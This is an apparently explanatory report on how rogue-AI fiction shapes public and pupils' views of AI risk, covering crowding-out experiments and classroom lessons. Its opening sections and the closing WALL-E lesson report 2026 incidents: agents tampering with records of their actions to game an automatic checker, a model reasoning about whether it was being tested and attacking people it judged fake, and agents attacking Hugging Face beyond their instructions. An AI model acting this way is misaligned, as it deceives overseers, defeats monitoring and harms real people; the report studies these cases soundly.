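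HAL also deceives the crew, and deception by AI is now a practical concern. In July, agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small trials aimed at the automatic checker the agents expected, and METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Rein also judges that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

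That may be changing. Developers often monitor an AI system by having another one review its actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

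One scene in *2001* anticipates a problem that AI testers now face. Two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss HAL where it cannot hear them, but HAL reads their lips and learns that they doubt it. Testers would likewise prefer a model not to know when they are testing it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. It did so especially often in tests of whether it would resist being shut down, which are among the tests where an accurate result matters most.

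If a model suspects it is being tested, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally acts. The suspicion is not itself misbehaviour, and the model may act the same either way.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be dangerous when it is wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

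HAL does not make this mistake. It knows that the astronauts are real, and it kills them because they threaten the mission and plan to disconnect it. This portrayal is misleading because it makes the danger look like a clear-headed decision to murder. The behavior Järviniemi and colleagues describe is harder to dramatize, because the model's stated reasons do not match its other answers and it is difficult to say what, if anything, it had concluded about the people involved.

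HAL's record is misleading too. It boasts that no computer of its kind has ever made a mistake, so its first error means something has gone terribly wrong. Real AI systems make mistakes every day, and most of those mistakes don't mean that. HAL is also one machine in one room, so the surviving astronaut can disconnect it with a simple tool, but nobody could have stopped 1,200 agents that way.

### Harm without a rogue AI

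Much of the harm that young people see from AI happens when a system does what its user asks. In the UK, 14% of children aged 8 to 12 had seen people their age use AI to make rude or inappropriate pictures or videos of others, equivalent to about four in a class of 28. That figure covers children who saw this happen, not those who made the images or appeared in them, and several children may have seen the same picture.

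In these cases, a person wanted the picture and asked the AI for it, so the AI has not escaped anyone's control, though it may lack a safeguard it should have. Switching off one app would not stop that person from trying another. The closest fictional parallel is the human hacker in the *Black Mirror* episode "Hated in the Nation", who turns robotic bees into weapons. The distinction between misuse and exceeding instructions is slightly less clear in the July incidents, because AISI runs its hacking tests partly to find out what criminals could do with the same models.

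False output and over-reliance are less dramatic still, but they affected even the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. METR's team could not read millions of words in six days, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

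The team checked what it could and published a list of these problems, but it had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it. It could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, had deliberately misled the team. A pupil who pastes a chatbot's summary into an essay has a similar problem on a smaller scale, and usually has less than six days to check the summary.

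## Do takeover stories distract from present harms or make real warnings easy to dismiss?

Some critics think takeover stories distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Others think the stories make people dismiss real warnings because they sound like film plots. Experiments with adults have found little sign of the first effect. Nobody seems to have tested the second directly, and the research on both leaves out children and adolescents.

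### Why critics think takeover stories distract

According to the crowding-out argument, people have limited attention for the dangers of AI, and stories like *The Terminator* draw it to machines that escape human control. The more people think about a takeover, the less they would think and worry about bias, surveillance and misinformation. Many critics also expect governments and companies to do less about these problems as a result.

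The argument that takeover stories distract from present harms fails if worrying more about one AI risk doesn't make people worry less about others. A film that makes someone warier of AI in general could also make them more worried about surveillance.

Isabella Hermann (not the Hermann who studied television viewing) traces the problem to the needs of drama in her 2021 paper, *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. A film needs characters, so its AI usually has a will of its own and often a human actor's face. Hermann argues that people who take this literally miss the real risks, which come from governments and companies using AI to score, manipulate, exploit and spy on people. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava charms a programmer into helping her escape, and viewers may end up debating whether she is conscious. Hermann would rather they worried about unseen software that manipulates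 them for someone else's profit or political gain.

Hermann objects only to taking the films literally. Read as a metaphor, for example, HAL can stand for any organisation that blames "human error" instead of admitting its own faults. Literal viewing may be rare among young adults, since only two of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest called science fiction highly realistic.

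Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, extend this criticism beyond fiction. They distinguish strong AI narratives, which give AI human or superhuman abilities such as consciousness or the power to wage war on humanity, from weak AI narratives, which are about existing systems that do particular jobs, such as translating text or recognising faces. "Weak" here means narrow, and these systems can still have large effects on people.

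Most science fiction about AI depicts strong AI, though the thriller *Kimi* (2022) is about a voice assistant and surveillance. News stories can also be about strong AI. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and compared it to a child of seven or eight. Google denied that LaMDA was sentient, but the story spread widely. Bory and colleagues fear that narratives about strong AI could draw political attention away from the harms of existing systems, and they want public debate to centre on narratives about weak AI.

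This distinction soon became harder to apply. Bory and colleagues wrote that all existing AI systems were narrow and that strong AI was material only for science fiction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were real, organised themselves and chose a target nobody had given them, so a factual report about them has features of both kinds of narrative. Critics can no longer assume that every story about AI escaping control describes a distant possibility.

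Chubb and colleagues found similar fears among the 25 scholars they interviewed in the summer of 2020. When asked about common stories, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film. They disagreed about the likelihood of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) but agreed that the subject drew attention away from what AI can do now. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in a story to see whether it still made sense.

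The stories they missed were mostly about ordinary life, such as AI in farming, postal sorting and housework. These stories are less sensational, so they attract less attention and advertising money.

None of this research measured whether concern about present harms had fallen. Hermann interpreted films, Bory and colleagues examined public debates and policy documents, and Chubb and colleagues asked specialists what they thought influenced the public. The surveys of adolescents also give little support to the argument that takeover stories distract from present harms. Pew asked US adolescents who expected AI to harm society to give their main reason, and far more wrote about over-reliance and lost jobs than about AI itself as a threat.

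### An experiment with 10,800 adults

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report the best test of crowding out so far. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. All participants were adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

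The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either five headlines with short introductions or none. One group saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, another saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw headlines about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

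Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true, so the p-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
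|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
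| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest staying the same.

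Six of the seven ratings for present harms rose, although only one rise was statistically significant. Crowding out should have lowered them. The seventh rating fell in the second experiment, where people who saw catastrophe headlines thought present harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. But the third experiment had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the British half of the test.

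In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Reading five headlines is very different from watching a film. Headlines have no characters to care about, and two hours with Sarah Connor might hold someone's attention better than a few sentences. Hoes can obscure this difference by describing the catastrophe headlines as "sci-fi doom" on social media, a phrase that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, calls "totally inappropriate". The experiments also cannot show what happens after years of such stories, or whether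 a 12-year-old would respond like an adult.

The ratings may also have made crowding out hard to see, because people can rate every danger eight out of ten even though their time for each is limited. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank the risks in the earlier experiments, but their article tests distraction mainly with separate ratings. A tougher test would have people divide a sum of money between dangers, or choose which of several articles to read next.

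*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* describes the rival view, that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. The results fit this view slightly better than the view that one worry crowds out others. Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, which also fits the rival view slightly better.

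Pollsters could check at little cost whether fears of an AI takeover crowd out young people's other concerns about AI. A 2024 YouGov poll asked US teenagers about misinformation, deepfakes and AI escaping human control. If takeover fears have this effect, the 47% who were concerned about escape should be less concerned about misinformation than the other teenagers polled. The published percentages do not show whether they were.

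### Could politicians be distracted even if the public is not?

Limited attention is a bigger problem for institutions than for individuals. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on human extinction cannot spend that morning on biased hiring software, and a research grant can only go to one project. The research overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the question of effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

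Bory and colleagues found narratives about strong AI mainly in the speeches and introductions that surround AI policy. For instance, a draft report for a European Parliament committee suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The rules themselves are much more practical. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, border control and access to public services, and Bory and colleagues found no clear reference to strong AI in its account of risks.

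Years of talk about superintelligence did not stop European lawmakers from regulating ordinary AI systems, which counts against the argument that takeover stories distract from present harms. The rules might have been tougher or come sooner without that talk, but there is no comparison case to test this.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of one political version of the argument, which holds that talk of existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) creates hype and investment that distract from present harms. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, this would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. Companies have their own reasons to care about these harms, which can damage their brands.

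According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The Lords still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out. The paper adds that people in poorer countries may have the most to lose when wealthy countries decide which risks take priority.

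A *Nature* editorial made a similar case, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Attention to takeover might therefore be worthwhile even if it does take something away from other problems. The crowding-out argument needs a judgement about how likely a takeover is, which experiments on headlines can't provide.

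### Can a film make a true warning sound silly?

Takeover stories may also make real warnings easier to dismiss. People who know that *The Terminator* is invented may notice that a real warning resembles it and disbelieve the warning too. They would then take the warning less seriously than if they had never heard of the film. This is almost the opposite of the concern that people take takeover stories so seriously that they neglect present harms. Both effects could occur in different people, but the same film is unlikely to make one person preoccupied with takeover and dismissive of it at the same time.

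People who warn about AI have complained for years that takeover stories make their warnings easy to dismiss. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast, quoted by the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug, that "crazy sci-fi" about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of such films find the idea ridiculous. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, complained of journalists "putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article they publish".

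People concerned about present harms dislike these pictures too. According to AIhub, the Better Images of AI project began because its founders thought repeated visual clichés, many of them from science fiction, stop people from understanding AI's real effects on society and the environment.

Yudkowsky made a more general argument in 2007. When he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. People may ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war were a historical case, even though few of them believe that a film predicts the future.

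Yudkowsky's objection is partly about probability. A forecaster can give an outcome a 30% chance, but a storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, and every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Yudkowsky counts the evidence needed to single out a scenario in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Suppose the future in *The Matrix* (1999), where machines keep people in capsules, is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures. It would take 98 bits to narrow these down to four, and only two more to pick out one. Almost all the evidence is needed just to find a scenario worth considering, and someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has chosen that scenario without it.

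Yudkowsky also thinks films lead people to ask the wrong questions. An army of robots suggests a war between us and them, so people wonder who will win. They are less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first AIs. He thinks the worst effect is that people use the film-maker's imagination instead of their own. Vicsek and Pinter later found something similar among students in Budapest, who could describe disasters in detail but struggled to imagine a good future.

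By the same reasoning, a silly film about AI attacking people is no reason to dismiss the risk, because films aren't evidence either way. But Yudkowsky's argument is about how people should reason, and his evidence of how they do reason comes from his own conversations.

Skluug thinks it is a mistake to deny that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. Both the film and the real concern involve an AI that is more powerful than people and does not share their goals. In the first two films, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them. Skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that a superior intelligence would not give humans such a fair fight. But someone who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, then describes machines wiping out humanity, will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

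This is a good defence of the plot's basic logic, and the 2026 incidents partly support it, since the agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to an end and showed no sign of hatred. However, it doesn't answer Piper's concern, because the resemblance could make listeners laugh even if it is accurate.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have directly tested, in any age group, whether takeover stories make people dismiss real warnings. The closest evidence comes from Carpenter's survey of 1,000 Americans, in which the words "killer robots" had almost no effect on opposition to autonomous weapons. Carpenter thought the words might either frighten people or make the issue seem trivial. The result is mild evidence against both effects, though the label is a much weaker reminder of a film than a photograph of a metal skull.

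Other research gives some reason to think that takeover stories could make real warnings easier to dismiss. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, British filmgoers were more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely. A few of the Budapest students said overblown films had made them more positive about AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research suggesting that stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes, unlike stories about a cyborg from the future.

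In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups of adolescents the same accurate article about an AI system that exceeded its instructions, illustrated for one group with a Terminator and for the other with a photograph of a data centre. They would ask separately how believable and how worrying the article was, because the Terminator could make it both more frightening and less believable. They would also ask what, if anything, should happen next. About 800 adolescents would probably be enough to detect even a small effect.

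### What the stories make possible

Takeover stories give people a way to start talking about an unfamiliar danger. A 15-year-old who has never heard of an AI agent can still discuss why HAL would not open the doors, and a teacher or parent can build on that. Few other examples are as widely known. In a 2019 German Informatics Society survey of Germans, the Terminator, R2-D2 and KITT (the talking car from *Knight Rider*) ranked among both the best-known and the most influential AIs in science fiction.

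Jokes about films can also ease a tense discussion. Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* describes how silly references to science fiction let people who strongly disagree about policy laugh together and feel they belong to the same group of nerds.

The stories might also influence policy. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias in AI, says that pop culture has "huge power" over how people think. Bory and colleagues cite research by Christoph Ernst that links ideas from the *Terminator* and *Alien* films to a 2013 shift in US military policy towards weapons that carry out missions autonomously. But a resemblance between a document and a film does not show that one influenced the other, and officials could have reached the same policy by following advances in engineering.

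### Killer robots at the United Nations

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a better-documented case. In May 2014, governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss these weapons. Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) reports that 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave presentations and delegates from 87 countries spoke.

Some participants did refer to films. Nils Melzer, a security expert, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who supports developing such weapons, accused the campaigners of relying on "pathos" and "hype". The campaigners sometimes used films themselves, and one of their articles that year was titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". But Carpenter found that most of the science fiction imagery came from the media and independent bloggers.

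For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed important campaign events. This is good evidence of how people in the debate used science fiction, but it cannot show whether governments would have met without science fiction. They might well have, since campaigners won a treaty in 1997 banning landmines, which have never been a staple of the genre.

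Films might have helped by turning the public against the weapons, but Young and Carpenter's survey makes this unlikely, since only devoted fans responded to reminders of films. In their summary for Good Authority, they suggest pop culture may not have much effect on people's views of foreign policy. Films might also have helped the campaign get noticed. Campaigners told Carpenter they had chosen the name "killer robots" mainly to attract the media, and it seems to have worked. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect, and attracting press coverage falls far short of securing a treaty.

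Asteroids are a more hopeful example. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, calls efforts to prepare for an impact a success story and notes that political support coincided with the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998). But Ord also mentions a comet's collision with Jupiter, which was widely reported in 1994. The films may have helped, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the real collision, which politicians had already seen. Anyone who tries to credit films for an AI law passed after July 2026 will have the same difficulty, because lawmakers will have read about real AI agents breaking into a company.

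## What happens when rogue-AI stories are used in schools?

Teachers use fiction about AI mainly to get pupils talking, and pupils tend to enjoy it. There is much less evidence that they learn more, and a film can leave them with new misconceptions if the class doesn't go over its mistakes. No evaluation seems to have tested whether a rogue-AI story helps pupils understand how real AI systems fail, or whether it makes them more afraid of AI.

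### Stories in English and computing classes

*Science Fiction May Be the Key to Helping Students Understand AI* (Klein, 2024), an Education Week article, describes American high-school teachers who pair stories with factual texts. Jeremy Sell, an English teacher in California, ran a summer course on AI and science fiction. To show students that "the cloud" consists of real machines, Sell used an infographic about the life cycle of an Amazon Echo and a documentary about a huge electronic-waste dump in Africa. Sell paired these with "Folding Beijing", a story in which automation has left many people without work. The poorest class spends most of its time underground and comes up for a few hours to process waste. When a character asks why machines don't do this job, the answer is that the workers would riot if they had nothing to do.

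Andrew Smith, who teaches computer science in Vermont, uses "The Golden Elephant", a story set in Mumbai in 2041. A teenage girl makes a date with a boy from a lower caste, and her family's insurance premiums go up. The insurer's AI has learned from data in which the castes rarely mix, so it counts the date as a risk.

In both of these stories, the technology does roughly what its owners want, so neither is a rogue-AI story. The harm falls on people who have little say in the matter. This is closer to what teenagers are likely to encounter than a robot uprising is, and it lets a class debate more than whether humans or machines would win.

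The teachers think fiction adds something that facts alone do not. Sell says teenagers quickly lose interest in a film about toxic waste, and Matt Johnson, who teaches physics and AI in California, says students who only hear a lecture tend to memorise ideas without connecting them. These are teachers' impressions, and Klein reports no tests of what students learned. The method also has practical problems. Smith had to learn how to run a discussion in which quieter students got a turn, and Johnson says many science and technology teachers are not big readers.

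Science teachers have also long used films as a source of mistakes to correct. *Science Fiction and Science Education* (2002), a teachers' article with a sample lesson on *Twister*, recommends using films to find out what pupils misunderstand, since many of their misunderstandings come from films. Kafka and Barnett (2007), in *Using Science Fiction Movie Scenes to Support Critical Analysis of Science*, describe a science class in which elementary-school teachers criticised scenes from *Red Planet* and *The Core*. In SERC's *Movie Clip Lesson Plan* (2007), students find a clip that gets earth science wrong and devise a demonstration to prove the error.

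AI films are harder to correct with a classroom demonstration. A teacher can show in a minute that sound does not travel through a vacuum, but no demonstration will settle what a machine more intelligent than any human would do. A class can still test smaller claims in these films, such as the idea that a computer is always right.

Pupils can also act out a story that has no villain, in which any harm would come from people's decisions. In the game *Agents of ViTAL* (2026), middle-school pupils decide whether a fictional school should adopt PresenterPal, an AI system that gives feedback in class. They collect evidence, such as newspaper cuttings about data breaches, and choose whether to store pupils' data at the school or in the cloud on a limited budget. They then rank the risks and benefits in a group chat.

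### Do AI courses mention a takeover?

Schools increasingly teach AI literacy, which roughly means knowing enough about AI to use it and judge it. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found that the term covers everything from young children playing with social robots to undergraduates learning to write chatbot prompts. One of the most influential frameworks, from 2019, has five "big ideas": computers perceive the world through sensors, AI agents reason with models of the world, computers learn from data, natural interaction with humans is hard to build, and AI can affect society for better or worse. None of the five is about fiction or loss of control, though a lesson on AI's effects on society could include both.

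Some programmes described in 2026 also concentrate on subjects other than rogue AI. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated workshops by the charity Day of AI Australia. The workshops' five lessons cover how AI works, ethics, safety and privacy, misinformation, and careers. "Safety" here means deepfakes, misinformation and personal data, not AI systems that act against instructions. *Agents of ViTAL* deals with privacy, bias and environmental impact.

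The third programme, described in *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026), comes closest to rogue AI. Pupils study realistic cases from areas such as hiring, health care and surveillance. They weigh automation against human oversight, say under what conditions they would allow a system, and propose safeguards. A class could easily apply the same questions to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

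Three programmes are a small sample, and official curricula may differ. The Australian workshops and the course on realistic cases predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so newer courses may spend more time on loss of control. But if a course leaves that topic out, pupils will keep learning about it mostly from films, friends and the news.

### Changing an idea pupils already have

A pupil who thinks of AI as a robot with a mind of its own can fit new facts into that picture without correcting it. For example, if a teacher explains that AI learns from data, the pupil may conclude that the robot studies people's data and then decides to attack them.

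Education researchers call the alternative "conceptual change". Pupils first write down or draw what they believe so the teacher can see it. They then use the belief to make a prediction, and find that the prediction fails. Finally, they work out an explanation that fits what they saw and try it on a new case. The failed prediction matters because people have little reason to give up an idea that still seems to work.

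Petit and Solbes (2023), in *Aprendiendo ciencia y sobre ciencia en las aulas de secundaria con cine*, used film clips to teach physics to 72 Spanish pupils, aged roughly 13 to 15. The pupils first answered a questionnaire about sound, light and gravity. They then watched 46 seconds of *Lost in Space*, in which a spaceship explodes loudly, and a video of a balloon bursting almost silently in a vacuum chamber, and had to explain the difference in a discussion. When they answered the questionnaire again at least three weeks later, many more of them knew that sound cannot cross a vacuum. The improvement was about one standard deviation, which is large.

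Pupils did not get better at explaining the difference between mass and weight, which the lessons had covered in less depth. This suggests that they corrected the particular ideas they had tested but did not get better at physics in general. However, one question on the second questionnaire asked about the same balloon, and the study had no comparison group, so pupils might have learned just as much from the balloon without the spaceship.

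Similar methods can work for beliefs about AI. *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, mostly without computers, for 31 fifth-graders aged about 10 or 11. In early answers, pupils credited AI with emotions and moral superiority. The researchers attribute this to media stories, although they do not report what the pupils had watched. In one activity, pupils trained a program to recognise fish and saw that it made mistakes if someone had labelled an apple as a fish, which makes it hard to keep believing that machines are wiser than people.

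The fish program had given pupils evidence about mistakes, and 17 of the 23 who took the final test correctly recognised errors that AI might make. The program had given them no evidence about emotions, and only six discussed whether AI has feelings. Carrisi and colleagues conclude that pupils still found this question difficult.

*Exploring middle school students' common naive conceptions of Artificial Intelligence concepts* followed 14 American pupils, 12 of them boys, through a five-day summer camp for grades six to eight (ages 11 to 14). At the start, many thought that AI was the same as automation or robotics, that it could solve any problem, that it was intelligent from the beginning, that any data would do, and that ethics had nothing to do with it. None of these ideas involved an AI takeover. If anything, the pupils had too much faith in AI. One proposed an AI woodchopper to spare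 his father's back but could not say how it would work.

The camp gave pupils chances to find out they were wrong. Teams trained programs to play noughts and crosses. Some teams clicked at random to produce data quickly, and their programs lost to one that had learned from good play. By the end of the week, pupils described AI as something that learns from data and can be biased. But they were volunteers who had been to coding or science camps before, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked what they believed a month later. Some may have repeated what the teachers kept telling them.

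The researchers suggest that films such as *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* contributed to the robot image. This is a guess, because they observed what the pupils did at the camp but didn't observe what the pupils had seen at home.

### What pupils learn from a film on its own

The best evidence that a film can give students mistaken ideas comes from earth science. For *The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science* (2006), Barnett, Wagner and colleagues studied 82 American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, in five classes with the same teacher. After all five classes had a four-week unit on the Earth, three watched *The Core* (2003), in which scientists travel to the centre of the Earth to restart its rotation. The other two finished their coursework portfolios.

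The groups did equally well on 16 of the 19 questions in the final test. Pupils who had seen the film were more likely to think that the Earth's inner core is liquid, when it is solid. The researchers also interviewed 38 pupils two weeks later, including 22 who had seen the film. Many of those 22 confidently explained the Earth using ideas from *The Core*, even though they had spent four weeks learning the correct ones.

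Barnett and colleagues think the film was persuasive because its hero is a scientist who gets some of the basics right, which makes the rest sound plausible. But the pupils who worked on their portfolios were also revising the unit, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also compared whole classes, which may have had different habits.

Films about AI mix truth and invention in a similar way. In *Terminator 2*, the Terminator explains that its processor is a neural network that can learn. Real neural networks do learn. A few scenes later, it says that Skynet learned faster and faster until it became self-aware. A 14-year-old who has just heard about neural networks in class could think that self-awareness is the next step after learning.

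Pupils who already imagine AI as a metal person would also spend two hours watching one, and nothing in the film's plot would make them doubt that image. No study has tested this with a film about AI, but the classes in the experiment with *The Core* saw that film as a treat at the end of a unit, and the results are a reason not to show a film about AI in the same way.

### Interest is easier to raise than understanding

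Discussing the clips is not always enough to improve learning. In *Science fiction video supplementing earth science instruction* (2019), a Montana State University project, a teacher taught two chapters in the usual way and two with science fiction clips and discussion. Students enjoyed the clips but scored no better on tests with them. The summary does not give the students' number or ages, but the project compared lessons with and without clips, which Petit and Solbes did not.

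Petit and Solbes also tried to improve pupils' image of science. They showed 92 pupils, aged roughly 13 to 17, clips from *Soylent Green* and *Mad Max*, in which people blame scientists for a ruined world, and discussed with them whether the blame was fair. Another activity compared the eccentric inventor in *Back to the Future* with the astronomer in *Contact*. Before and after the activities, each pupil wrote three ideas on each of three subjects.

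| Subject | Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Positive | 49 | 101 |
| Scientists | Positive | 66 | 104 |
| Scientists | Negative | 31 | 13 |
| Scientists | Distorted (for example, always in a white coat) | 109 | 90 |
| Science's role in the future | Positive | 54 | 88 |
| Science's role in the future | Negative | 19 | 33 |

The last row is the most relevant to rogue-AI stories. After a lesson designed to correct the films' gloomy view of the future, pupils gave more negative answers about it. The rise was not statistically significant, and positive answers rose as well. Petit and Solbes suspect that the images of catastrophe had slightly more effect than the discussion. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire asked what ideas science fiction conveys, so a pupil who had just watched *Mad Max* could answer that it shows a terrible future without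 expecting one.

The study most closely related to AI fiction involved university students. For the thesis *Applying Science Fiction to Course Design*, Ma (2019) asked volunteers from an introductory AI course for bachelor's students in Finland to watch "Hated in the Nation", the *Black Mirror* episode about robotic bees. About 170 students completed the course and 44 took part, in return for extra marks and a chance to win cinema tickets. Ma does not report the students' ages.

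Students rated 12 statements from 1 (extremely agree) to 6 (extremely disagree). Their ratings averaged 1.89 for enjoying the episode and 1.84 for whether it helped them think critically about the ethics of AI. They agreed least that it helped them understand the technology, with an average of 3.14. One student objected that it took an hour and a half to learn very little.

Of the 44 students, 41 discussed ethical problems in their written answers. One asked whether the developer, the government, the police or the hacker was to blame for the killings. But these answers may reflect the course as well as the episode, because the course included a lecture on ethics, the students wrote their answers after it ended, and Ma had asked them to relate the episode to what they had studied. The thesis shows that students liked the episode and could write about it, but without a comparison group or an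 earlier test, it can't show whether the episode taught them anything.

The Australian workshops lasted a single day and used no fiction. Bergh and colleagues surveyed 205 pupils aged 12 to 17 at three schools beforehand and 163 afterwards. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by a medium amount (an effect size of 0.445, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 medium), as did their ratings of how well they understood how people train AI systems (0.399) and how bias and errors arise (0.302). Interest in a career in AI rose less (0.189). By contrast, students enjoyed "Hated in the Nation" more than they learned from it.

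The figures need some caution. The surveys were anonymous, so Bergh and colleagues could not match each pupil's answers from before and after the workshops, and 35 pupils at one school did not complete the second survey. Two of the schools were for girls only, and two of the five researchers work for the charity that ran the workshops. Most of the results are pupils' opinions of their own knowledge. One question came closer to testing that knowledge by asking which products use AI. The share who correctly chose Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, but both before and after the workshops, about 30% thought that a calculator uses AI.

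Pupils' attitudes hardly changed. The only significant change was in how much they worried about AI's effect on their own future jobs, and it was so small that it may be due to chance. The published results do not show whether that worry rose or fell.

None of these studies included a question about whether pupils were afraid of AI escaping human control. A few touched on ways AI can fail, mainly errors, bias and bad training data, but none tested whether pupils could recognise reward hacking, deception or an agent exceeding its instructions. A pupil could therefore do well on every test described above and still believe that AI becomes dangerous only when it starts to hate people.

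### A lesson with *WALL-E*

A lesson on failure modes could begin with the autopilot in *WALL-E*, a film gentle enough for most 10-year-olds. Pupils first draw an AI system and write down why they think one might turn against people. The teacher then shows the short scene in which the ship's captain wants to go home to Earth and the autopilot refuses.

Pupils answer three questions about the scene. They then read a short account of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 and answer the same questions again.

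| Question | The autopilot in *WALL-E* | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people tell it to do? | Stay away from Earth, because the planet was too polluted to live on | Break into test programs by a set method, which was impossible for some of them |
| What did it do? | Kept to the order, and locked up the captain, after a living plant showed that Earth was recovering | Worked together to attack another company, mostly to find out how the test was scored |
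| Who could have noticed? | The captain, if anyone had told him about the secret order | OpenAI's staff, who paused some tests after an outage a week earlier and then restarted them |

The comparison challenges the idea that a machine must hate people to harm them, because neither machine hates them. It also shows the part people played, since someone gave the autopilot its order centuries earlier and never arranged for anyone to review it.

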